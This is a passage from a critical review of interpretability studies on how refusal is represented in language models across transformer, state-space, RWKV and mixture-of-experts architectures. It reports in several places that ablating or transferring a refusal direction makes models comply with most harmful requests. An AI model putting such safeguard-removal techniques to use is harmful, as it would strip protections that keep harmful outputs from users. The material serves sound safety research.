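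The researchers then added each direction to the models' activations. At high strength, nearly every direction made Gemma refuse almost all requests, including harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma cite its own limitations when refusing, while directions from harmful requests mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

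Any directions that make the model refuse nearly everything will look alike. At a lower strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. According to the paper's own appendix, the curves differ at moderate strength and converge to the near-identical results at high strength.

Removing directions gave a less uniform result. In Gemma, ten of the eleven directions each changed at most 4% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts when removed alone. Directions built from a mixture of all eleven kinds changed 46% on average, which suggests that the kinds share a component that no single-kind direction captures well. But in Qwen, two directions built from different selections of prompts in the same dataset changed 12.5% and 87.1% of refusals. A failed removal may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the direction rather than a separate mechanism.

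Sparse autoencoders gave more direct evidence of a shared core. For each kind of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 features in Gemma whose activity best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. In each of three layers, about 880 features were on all 11 lists. The rest were tied to particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers. Adding a few of the top features to the activations increased refusal much more than adding random features did.

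However, the size of the core is uncertain. Ten of the eleven kinds used the same pool of harmless prompts, so part of the overlap could come from those shared prompts. A list of 1,000 features is also long for a dictionary in which few are active at once. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguish the prompts, ties could fill the remaining places with the same inactive features on every list.

### Refusal as a cone

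If many directions can trigger refusal, the single direction that researchers extract may be one choice among many. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimization instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until adding it induced refusal and ablating it suppressed refusal, with little effect on harmless prompts. They then extended the search to whole regions of directions, called concept cones. A cone consists of every nonzero combination

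$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ basis vectors at right angles to one another. With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, for example, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction from the earlier example, along with infinitely many others.

Researchers have found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Within Qwen2.5, larger models supported cones of more dimensions, perhaps because their activation vectors have more dimensions. A cone's basis vectors are at right angles, so two directions can both control refusal even if the cosine between them is 0. Even if a rotation aligned two models' cones exactly, researchers could report different directions because their prompts or methods picked out different parts of the cone.

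Finding two refusal directions at right angles also does not establish that they are separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, a second direction at right angles to it became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

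They used a search that penalized such changes and found several nearly independent directions whose ablation reduced refusal more than ablating random vectors did. Each additional direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, which is the best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. But the search optimized every direction toward the same target answers, so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal. It could also find directions that affect refusal when manipulated but matter little in ordinary use. To address this concern, the researchers showed that changing only the prompt could suppress one of the independent directions.

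### Differences that come from training history

Two directions in one model might also differ because the model learned them at different times, so comparing them could reveal the order of training rather than how refusal works. Chat models learn from different data, often at different stages, to decline questions they can't answer and requests they shouldn't answer, and developers seldom disclose the details.

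*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tries to remove this confound along with differences in wording. Its test set has 213 groups of four prompts. One template asks how to find a target's phone number. In one version, the target is fictional, so the model can't know the answer. In another, the target is real and sensitive, so the model should decline. The other two are close rewordings that the model can properly answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with identical settings, first on knowledge-based refusal and then on safety-based refusal, so that the two kinds of refusal would have the same training history in every model.

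At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.75 in the retrained models and 0.71 to 0.79 in the original models. The overlap therefore changed little after a common final stage of training. But the retraining started from finished chat models and may have been too light to erase the effects of their earlier training, so the result doesn't show that training history is irrelevant.

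The overlap was also uneven. Probes trained on safety-based refusals classified the knowledge-based prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, while probes trained on knowledge-based refusals classified the safety-based prompts with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Part of this gap could come from measuring accuracy at a fixed cutoff. Signals specific to one kind of refusal emerged mainly in the final layers, so the researchers infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason, such as missing information or the law.

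That account fits the shared core and specialized tail in the study of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosines are harder to compare because they depend heavily on the prompts, even within one model. In the earlier study, the direction for requests beyond Gemma's abilities had a cosine of 0.30 with a safety direction from one dataset and 0.69 with one from another.

### Can a projection reveal the effect of architecture?

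In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes each of Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom, a model from the BigScience research collaboration. They concluded that refusal is nonlinear and that its structure varies by architecture. They compressed each layer's activations into a few dimensions and measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separated. A score of 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation.

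Of the three projections used, principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed mainly to keep each point close to its original neighbors. With PCA, separation peaked early in Qwen (layers 1 and 4), slightly later in Bloom and late in Llama. The nonlinear projections separated the prompts better in every model, with scores as strong as −0.89, while PCA's best was −0.51.

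Those better scores don't show that refusal is nonlinear. PCA doesn't use the labels marking which prompts are harmful, so it can discard a direction that perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts if the activations vary little along it. The nonlinear methods tend to pull neighboring points into compact clusters, and can do so even when a flat boundary separates the two groups. A fairer test would compare linear and nonlinear classifiers on the full activations. Zhou and colleagues' simple probes exceeded 95% accuracy on the full activations, although the prompts' wording may have helped.

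The claim about depth also depends on the projection. With UMAP, the larger Qwen model separated the prompts best at layer 18 of 28 and the larger Llama model at layer 15 of 28, the reverse of their order under PCA. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so an early peak could reflect differences in style. No intervention tested whether any of the separation affects refusal.

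Even if the depths were reliable, they wouldn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the model families Hildebrandt and colleagues chose also differ in how developers aligned them, from fine-tuning to preference optimization. The two Llama models share an ancestor, so they aren't independent examples of their architecture. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its Bloom models are instruction-tuned, which matters because a base model may have had no refusal training. At most, the study shows that two sets of prompts separate at different depths in these models under particular projections.

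### Three tests of sameness

A comparison between two models should therefore report three results separately.

| Test | Procedure | What can produce a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Same readout | Fit a map on unrelated text, carry a harm probe across it, and score prompts matched for wording | A map that is too flexible, or a probe that detects style |
| Same causal effect | Carry a refusal direction across the same map, then add it at moderate strength and ablate it, with random directions as controls | Steering so strong that the model refuses everything |
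| Same inputs | Change one property of a request at a time, such as its harm or its topic, and check whether refusal responds alike in both models | Prompts in which the properties always change together |

Two models could pass the second test and fail the third if one responds to actual harm and the other to alarming words. They would behave alike on most safety benchmarks but differ on harmful requests phrased mildly. Two models could also pass all three tests and still compute refusal in different layers or with different kinds of components.

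## Whether refusal is represented alike under attention, recurrence and expert routing

Some chat models use little or no attention to carry information through a text. If attention determines how models represent refusal, these models should represent it differently from transformers such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

### How information moves between tokens

A model must judge the words of a request together. "How do I kill" is harmless when followed by "a Python process" but not when followed by a person's name. By the last token, the network must have combined "kill" with whatever follows it, and architectures differ in how they do this.

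Attention keeps a record of every earlier token. At each new token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with each earlier token's key vector. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' value vectors. "Kill" stays directly available however long the text becomes, but each new token takes more computation than the last.

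Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a memory of fixed size instead. At token $t$, each layer updates its memory $h$ from the layer's input $x_t$ and then computes an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

$A$ is negative, so the first term keeps a fraction of the old memory. $B_t$ sets what the layer writes into memory and $C_t$ sets what it reads out, while $D$ passes the current token straight through. The layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token, so what stays in memory depends on the text. With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old memory, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and writes twenty times as much of the new token. "Kill" can affect the last token only if some of what the layer wrote for it survives all the updates in between.

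RWKV-6 also has a running memory but implements it differently. Each block has a time-mix part and a channel-mix part, and both start by blending the current token's vector with the previous token's, a step called token shift. The time-mix part uses the blend to update the memory, where older content fades at a rate that depends on the current token. The channel-mix part then transforms the vector much as an MLP block does in a transformer.

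Zamba2 7B is a hybrid. Most of its 81 layers use Mamba-2, a later state-space design, and 13 use attention. Those 13 layers share two sets of attention weights.

All of these designs still predict the next token, and in each of them every block adds its output to a residual stream. Researchers can therefore compute a refusal direction in any of them by the usual averaging.

### Carrying a direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba

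Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether a refusal direction from a transformer still works in the other designs. They ran two models on the same harmful and harmless prompts, which gave them a pair of activations for each prompt. They rescaled every coordinate to a common spread within each model, then looked for the rotation that best turned one model's activations into the other's. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If the columns of $X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the paired activations from the source and target models,

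$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \lVert RX_s - X_t\rVert^2 = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } X_tX_s^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The last equation factors a matrix into two rotations, $U$ and $V^\top$, and a stretch, $\Sigma$. Procrustes keeps the rotations and drops the stretch, which makes it a stricter test than an unconstrained linear map.

Bosco and Srinivasan first tested whether a probe for harmful prompts trained on one model would work on the other. A probe trained on Llama-3.1 8B and rotated into Falcon-Mamba's activation space separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, even when the prompts matched in wording. A probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself did equally well. When they fitted the rotation by pairing each Llama activation with a Falcon-Mamba activation from a different prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

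Since those scores were at the maximum, the paper also reports a harder test. XSTest contains safe prompts that sound harmful and contrasting unsafe prompts, sorted into categories such as privacy and discrimination. The harder test left out one of eight categories at a time, fitted everything on the other seven, and tested on the one left out. Both the rotated probe and Falcon-Mamba's own averaged 0.95. In discrimination, the hardest category, both fell, to 0.75 for the rotated probe and 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own.

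In the causal test, Bosco and Srinivasan removed the rotated refusal direction from the target model. Falcon-Mamba ordinarily complied with 10.5% of harmful requests. It complied with 44.0% when they removed the direction from Llama, 45.0% when they removed one from Mistral 7B, another transformer, and 41.5% when they removed Falcon-Mamba's own. When they removed a random direction, it complied with 9.0%. They had put that random direction through a map between Llama and Falcon-Mamba, then subtracted any part of it that lay along Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction.

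The results were less even in the other two models:

| Model and place of removal | Complied before | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In RWKV-6, removing a random direction had more than half the effect of removing Llama's direction. Part of this may come from errors by Llama Guard, the safety classifier that judged the answers. Two people rated a sample of the same answers without knowing which condition each came from. They rated 60.7% of 28 answers as harmful with Llama's direction removed, and 5.9% of 17 with the random one removed. The real gap is probably wider than the table shows, though these samples are small.

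At Zamba2's attention layers, the confidence intervals for the two removals overlap, so the effect there is uncertain. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the harm signal builds up mainly in the Mamba layers because there are many more of them. They estimate that the Mamba layers contribute about seven times as much in total as the attention layers, but they didn't test this by intervening on the signal.

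They also ran the transfer in reverse, from Falcon-Mamba to Llama, using a flexible linear map. Removing the mapped direction from Llama raised compliance from 2.5% to 79.0%, compared with 8.0% for a random direction. They describe only one reverse transfer with the stricter rotation, from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral. It produced mostly incoherent text, and they discounted it. The rotation therefore has causal support only for directions that come from a transformer.

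### How much a successful rotation proves

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation can't create a direction, so its success shows that the two models share a representation of refusal. The weak point is that they fit the rotation on harmful and harmless requests, which probably differ more in harm than in anything else.

Suppose that each model places harmful prompts at $+d/2$ and harmless ones at $-d/2$, for some direction $d$ of its own, and that everything else in the two models' activations is unrelated. With $n$ prompts, half of them harmful, the matrix that determines the rotation is then roughly

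$$X_tX_s^\top \approx \frac{n}{4}\, d_t d_s^\top$$

and the best rotation turns $d_s$ onto $d_t$. Two models could therefore pass the test with nothing in common except that each separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The measurements fit this account. After rotation, Llama's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction and 1.00 with RWKV-6's. Removing the rotated vector is therefore practically the same as removing the model's own direction, and the two should give similar results, as they did (44.0% and 41.5%). Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction had already shown that the model has a working refusal direction, and the causal test only confirms this.

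The result from the mismatched pairs is inconclusive. An AUROC of 0.33 suggests that the shuffle often paired a harmful prompt with a harmless one, which would disrupt the alignment of the harm directions along with everything else. Shuffling only within the harmful group and within the harmless group would show whether anything finer than the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts carries over.

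Bosco and Srinivasan also take the matching failures on hard categories as evidence that the rotation did more than find Falcon-Mamba's own harm direction. But a probe along that direction would fail in the same categories as Falcon-Mamba's own probe, because both would measure the same activations along nearly the same direction.

The map also rescales each coordinate, so it is less rigid than the word "rotation" implies, and the result depended on this rescaling. Without it, the directions transported from Llama and Mistral had cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and removing them barely changed the model's behavior.

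Another of their experiments gives better evidence of finer agreement. It compared two ways of using a small number of labeled prompts. One method computed a harm direction directly in Falcon-Mamba. The other used the prompts to fit a flexible map and transferred a direction that Llama had learned from many more examples. On a category of harm that neither method had seen, the transferred direction did better. Its AUROC was 0.78 against 0.75 with 4 labeled prompts, and 0.92 against 0.87 with 64. Both methods had the same labels in Falcon-Mamba, so the improvement must come from information in Llama that also holds in Falcon-Mamba. The gain is small, however, and disappears when the test prompts come from familiar categories.

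### Maps learned from ordinary prompts

Researchers had already moved steering directions between transformers. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues learned a map from one layer of one model to one layer of another, according to Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues' *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026). Oozeer and colleagues judged the map by its effect on behavior, for example by replacing an activation with its mapped version and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

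Sudakov and colleagues learned a map from all of one model's layers to all of another's at once. They used seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which gives 42 pairs counting each direction separately, and trained the maps on about a thousand general conversations. Each map first mixes the source model's layers in proportions that depend on the prompt, then uses a small network to convert the result into the target model's coordinates.

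To test the maps on refusal, they moved one model's activation into another model's space, applied the second model's refusal direction there, and mapped the change back. This suppressed refusal on three sets of harmful requests and worked better than the earlier kinds of map they compared. The maps' training included nothing specific to refusal, so the maps avoid the weakness in Bosco and Srinivasan's rotation. However, the results are averages over all model pairs, including pairs of Llama models that descend from a common ancestor.

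The learned maps matched early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones, but each layer drew on a band of several layers in the other model. Restricting each layer to a single counterpart made the maps worse, so a comparison that pairs layers one to one can miss part of what two models share. The correspondence was least clear in model pairs that included Gemma.

Bosco and Srinivasan compared very different architectures with a strict map, but fitted it on prompts chosen for harm. Sudakov and colleagues used general prompts, but their map is flexible and all their models are transformers. A rotation between a transformer and Falcon-Mamba, fitted on ordinary text, would be more convincing than either comparison, but neither paper reports one.

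### Where the direction has to be read

Bosco and Srinivasan claim that researchers must read refusal at a different place in each architecture. They base this claim on the distinction between a block's fresh output and the residual stream that receives it. Their rule is to estimate the refusal direction from the fresh output, which is the attention output in a transformer, the block output in Falcon-Mamba, and the time-mix output in RWKV-6.

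They tested the rule by strengthening refusal on harmful prompts with jailbreak text added. Falcon-Mamba normally complied with 98% of these prompts. A push along the direction estimated from the block output cut this to 6.0%, whether it was applied to the block output or to the residual stream. An equally strong push along a direction estimated from the residual stream produced broken text, which the judge scored as 100% compliance. In Mistral, compliance under these three pushes, in the same order, was 15.0%, 23.0% and 48.0%. They infer that the effect depends on where the direction is estimated, not on where the push is applied. In Falcon-Mamba, the two places of application are equivalent because a Mamba block adds only its output to the residual stream.

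The rule for where to read refusal is the same for every model and only the component's name changes, so it is a stretch to call the location architecture-specific. Even in transformers, attention has no special role. In Mistral, strengthening refusal at the MLP output cut compliance from 100% to 0%, while the best comparable intervention at the attention output cut it only to 85%.

Refusal can also be read from the residual stream. With much weaker steering, a direction estimated there lowered Llama's compliance from 27.5% to 7.5% without damaging the text. Arditi and colleagues found working directions in the residual streams of all 13 of their transformers, and Bosco and Srinivasan's transfers to RWKV-6 and Zamba2 start from a direction measured in Llama's residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan's results support the more modest rule that a direction estimated from a fresh output works over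 a wider range of strengths.

RWKV-6 provides the strongest evidence that architecture affects how refusal is represented. Adding a steering vector with four times the norm of a typical activation to its residual stream left compliance at 47.5%, while adding one with a quarter of the norm of a typical time-mix output to that output lowered compliance to 17.5%. But this is a single model, so its training could explain the result as easily as its recurrence.

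They also tested whether the parts found only in state-space models compute refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, harm could be read from the step size $\Delta$ with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for $B$ and 0.78 for $C$. But when they replaced $\Delta$ with a constant, harm was just as readable from the block output, and the model refused 95.8% of harmful requests instead of 91.7%, a difference of only one answer in 24. Refusal therefore doesn't depend on $\Delta$, the architecture's most distinctive component, even though $\Delta$ carries the harm signal.

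Much of one apparent difference between the architectures came from measuring them at different sites. Prompts that ask a model to play a character shift its activations in a consistent direction. The cosine between that direction and the refusal direction was between −0.30 and −0.49 in two Mamba models and RWKV-6, but 0.65 in Llama and 0.74 in Mistral. The Mamba and RWKV-6 figures came from outputs before they were added to the residual stream, while the Llama and Mistral figures came from the residual stream. At the transformers' attention outputs, the cosine was between −0.11 and 0.17.

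### Shared solution or shared data

Even if the models share a representation, their training could be the reason. These chat models learned from large amounts of overlapping web text. Developers also tend to draw their safety examples from a limited range of public datasets and from other chatbots' answers. Llama and Falcon-Mamba could refuse in similar ways because they imitated similar refusals.

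The strong form of the architecture view fails even if this possibility is true. Falcon-Mamba has no attention, and a single direction still controls much of its refusal, so attention isn't necessary for refusal to take that form. The overlap in data does undermine Bosco and Srinivasan's further conclusion that refusal is a function every model learns, because a common recipe would produce the same result without any general tendency to converge.

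A case in their appendix favors the training recipe as the explanation. Codestral-Mamba is a Mamba-2 code model with only light safety training. Harm was perfectly readable from its activations (AUROC 1.00), but no push along its refusal direction made it refuse before the text broke down. Falcon-Mamba, which uses an earlier version of the same design and had more safety training, refuses most harmful requests. Harm was also readable in five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters (AUROC 0.89 to 0.99), none of which had any post-training. Pretraining therefore seems to be enough to make harm readable, while control over refusal depends on post-training. The comparison is loose, since Codestral-Mamba and Falcon-Mamba also differ in developer and pretraining data.

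A clean test would compare models that have different architectures but the same training recipe. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid, which combines attention with recurrence, and Olmo 3, a closely related transformer, come closer to this than any pair in Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments.

### Experts and routers

Mixture-of-experts models change a different part of the network. They keep attention, so information moves between tokens as it does in Llama, but most or all of their layers replace the single MLP block with a set of smaller ones called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and converts the scores into probabilities $p_e$. Only the top few experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

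$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_e\,\mathrm{MLP}_e(x)$$

If the router gives four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and $k$ is 2, the output is 0.4 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. Some models rescale these weights so that they sum to 1. In each layer, Mixtral uses 2 of 8 experts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B uses 4 of 32, and Ai2's OLMoE uses 8 of 64.

In a model with expert routing, refusal could be concentrated in particular experts, which ordinary transformers don't have. Several research groups have noticed that some experts are much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and have suggested that a few "safety experts" hold much of a model's refusal behavior.

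In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired harmful requests that a model refused with disguised versions that it answered. They call an expert "safety-critical" if the disguised versions activate it more often. They report that ordinary safety training in OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B often left these experts unchanged. It strengthened experts that were already safe or changed the router to send harmful requests to the already safe experts. When they restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed.

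The alternative method first trains the safety-critical experts to refuse while holding the routing fixed. It then freezes the experts and adjusts the router so that disguised requests follow the same paths as plain ones. The resulting safety behavior survived a change of routing. If so, two training methods can put safety behavior in different components of the same architecture. The recipe determines which of the locations available in the experts and router the model uses.

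The experts that Liang and colleagues identify as safety-critical are also the ones most active when refusal fails. They may not be the experts that produce refusals, so the two uses of "safety expert" should be distinguished.

### Do a few experts hold refusal?

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested whether a few experts hold refusal in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. They ran each model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and recorded which expert the router ranked first for the last five tokens. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, a few experts ranked first much more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. In Mixtral, the differences were more evenly spread across experts.

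But the model also uses experts ranked below the first. In GPT-OSS, the top expert has just 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. The four selected experts together hold 15% of the router's total probability, compared with 12.5% for four picked at random from the 32. Marbut and colleagues therefore repeated the count with every selected expert included, and used entropy to measure how evenly the harmful-harmless differences were spread, with higher entropy meaning a more even spread. Most of the apparent concentration had come from counting only the top-ranked expert. With all selected experts included, entropy rose by 38% in GPT-OSS and from 1.66 to 2.80 in OLMoE without a system prompt. It hardly changed in Mixtral, where it was already high.

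They then tested whether the experts that stood out, the supposed safety experts, also had the most influence on refusal. For each expert, they computed a refusal direction from that expert's output alone and measured its effect on the model. In GPT-OSS, directions from the supposed safety experts worked better than directions from randomly chosen ones. Without a system prompt, they led the model to comply with 32% of harmful requests on average, against 12% for the random experts. The two groups were close in OLMoE, at 27% and 28%, and in Mixtral, at 25% and 23%. With a short safety instruction in the system prompt, Mixtral's supposed safety experts did worse than random ones, at 4% against 21%. How often an expert handles harmful prompts was therefore a useful guide to its influence on refusal in only one of the three models.

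A single expert can still have a large effect. Marbut and colleagues report that the best direction from one expert recovered on average 78% of the effect of the full refusal direction, or 54% when they searched only the layer and token where the full direction worked best. These percentages are somewhat inflated because they include requests that each model answers without intervention. OLMoE complied with 64% of harmful requests before intervention and 90% after the full one, so an intervention that did nothing would count as recovering 71%. Subtracting the starting rates lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%.

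The correction matters most for Mixtral. Intervening with one expert's direction at the restricted location left Mixtral's compliance at or below its starting rate under all three system prompts. In OLMoE, the same kind of intervention was nearly as effective as using the full direction. The models have different numbers of experts, but the contrast can't be attributed to that because their developers also trained them to refuse differently. OLMoE's weak refusals are a sign of this difference in training.

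Even a large effect doesn't mean that one expert computes refusal, because the expert may only pass on a harm signal from elsewhere. An expert's input is the residual stream, which already contains what attention and earlier layers have written.

In GPT-OSS, one expert at the restricted location recovered 69% of the full effect with no system prompt, but only 16% with a long, safety-focused one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusals learned in training depend more on the experts, while refusals prompted by written instructions depend more on attention, which carries information from those instructions to the current token. This would fit Arditi and colleagues' finding that Llama-2 had a second way of turning a safety prompt into refusals. Testing this explanation would require isolating the attention output in the same way, which Marbut and colleagues leave to future work.

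### Early detection and late refusal across languages

A model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Bengali. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) used this gap to find out which part of the refusal process depends on language. They studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that writes out its reasoning before answering and was built for English and the major languages of India. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English and five Indian languages.

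Sarvam-30B represented harm similarly across languages. At layer 11 of 19, harm directions from different Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. A probe for the prompt's language was also least accurate at that layer, at 40%, compared with 99.6% near the start of the network and 96% at the end. The English harm direction was longer than the others, so the signal was stronger in English.

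Kompella and Mahajan then compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied. The difference between the two was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. It was small in the early layers and grew about 37-fold between layer 4 and the last layer. Zhao and colleagues had found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in ordinary transformers, and a similar separation appears in this model, which uses expert routing.

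Adding the harm direction once, in the middle of the network, had no lasting effect because the change faded within about two layers. Adding it for every word Sarvam-30B wrote made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of cases. In this model, the harm signal seems to lead to refusal gradually during reasoning.

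The evidence for the late refusal direction is weaker and mostly correlational, since adding it produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. The experiments show that the early harm signal can cause refusal, but not that it does so through the late direction.

The set of experts that tracks harm seems to differ more between languages in later layers. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in a layer whose use best tracked harm. At layer 11, the English list shared five to seven experts with the list for each Indian language. By the last layer, it shared none to two, about what chance would produce. The lists may be noisy, since each picks ten experts out of 128 based on modest correlations. If the pattern is real, one network with a single architecture and training recipe uses largely different components for the same job in different languages. Two models that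 use different experts could then still share a harm signal.

Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Its lists of experts overlapped most in the middle layers and least at the end. In both models, a late expert layer pushed toward refusal while a late attention layer pushed against it. Amplifying the expert layers could raise refusal further in one model than in the other. Kompella and Mahajan attribute this difference to architecture, because Sarvam-30B has an expert that runs on every token and Qwen3 does not. But Sarvam-30B also reasons before answering, unlike the version of Qwen3 they tested, and different companies trained the two models on different data.

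## Whether refusal comes from pretraining or is built afterwards

A chat model has the same architecture as its base model, so architecture can't explain a difference in how the two represent refusal. They also share coordinates, so researchers can compare their directions without fitting a map between the two models. Any difference comes from post-training, apart from the effects of how researchers prompt each model.

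### Refusals from base models

In *base llms refuse too*, Connor Kissane and three colleagues tested whether models refuse requests before post-training. They gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused the harmful instructions about half as often as the chat models, but both groups refused only 3% of harmless ones. Something in the harmful requests therefore made the base models refuse more often, though it could have been the wording.

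To test whether base and chat models refuse in the same way, researchers extracted a refusal direction from each, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Adding either direction to a base model made it refuse over 88% of harmful requests, and could make it refuse harmless ones too. Ablating the direction almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

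Those two models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts in their pretraining data. LLaMA 1 7B is a better test, because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but apparently through a different mechanism than its chat version, Vicuna. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralizing. Adding the base model's refusal direction often produced a different kind of refusal, in which the model said it didn't understand or couldn't help. Ablation didn't reduce the base model's refusals. Ablating Vicuna's own direction reduced refusals in Vicuna, but ablating the base model's direction did not.

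Base models' refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the chat template. A reply under the post reports a larger effect in Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public and older than ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming incompetence. A base model continues text, so its refusals may be predictions of what an assistant would write in such a conversation rather than evidence of a settled tendency to refuse.

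### Moving a direction from the base model to the chat model

If post-training only strengthened an existing mechanism, the base model's refusal direction should also control the chat model. Du and colleagues tested this on the base, SFT and final Instruct versions of Llama-3.1 8B. They ablated refusal directions on 100 harmful requests and added them on 100 harmless ones.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
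|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The result is clearest in the Instruct model, where ablating its own direction nearly eliminated refusal but ablating the base model's direction hardly changed it. Adding the base model's direction also had little effect. Most of the Instruct model's refusal therefore doesn't depend on the direction found in the base model.

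The SFT model fits this account less well. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model refuses more readily, so even an imprecise direction is enough to trigger refusal, and that DPO later reduced this tendency in the Instruct model.

But the two models were trained with different recipes, so DPO is only one of many differences between them. Ai2 made the SFT model by training Meta's base model on its own Tulu 3 data, while Meta made the Instruct model with different data throughout. Du and colleagues also added each direction at a single strength. The base model's direction may have been just strong enough to change the SFT model's behavior and slightly too weak to change the Instruct model's, in which case 85% and 8% would exaggerate the difference. Ablation is the more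 reliable test because it doesn't depend on the length of the vector. In the SFT model, however, ablating even the native direction lowered refusal only from 99% to 79%, which leaves little room to detect an effect from the base model's direction.

The refusal direction from Ai2's SFT model worked fairly well in Meta's Instruct model, cutting refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. Ai2 and Meta had post-trained the same base model separately, yet arrived at related directions. Their safety data may have been similar, or the base model may have made some directions easier to learn. The base model could have this influence without already containing the final direction.

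Results from other model families are mixed. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the base model's direction lowered the chat model's refusals only from 98% to 87%, while ablating the chat model's own direction lowered them to zero. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the base model's direction lowered the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by ablating the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues count both as failed transfers because adding the base directions had only weak effects, but the ablation result for Qwen is close to a success. That result agrees with the finding in *base llms refuse too* that Qwen's base and chat models share a mechanism.

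Ablation had little effect on refusals in the base version of Llama 3.1, as in LLaMA 1. Meta released Llama 3.1 well after ChatGPT, so a lack of chatbot text in the pretraining data can't be the whole reason that the base model's refusals survive ablation. But the Llama 3.1 base model refused only 21% of harmful requests before ablation, so ablation had few refusals to remove.

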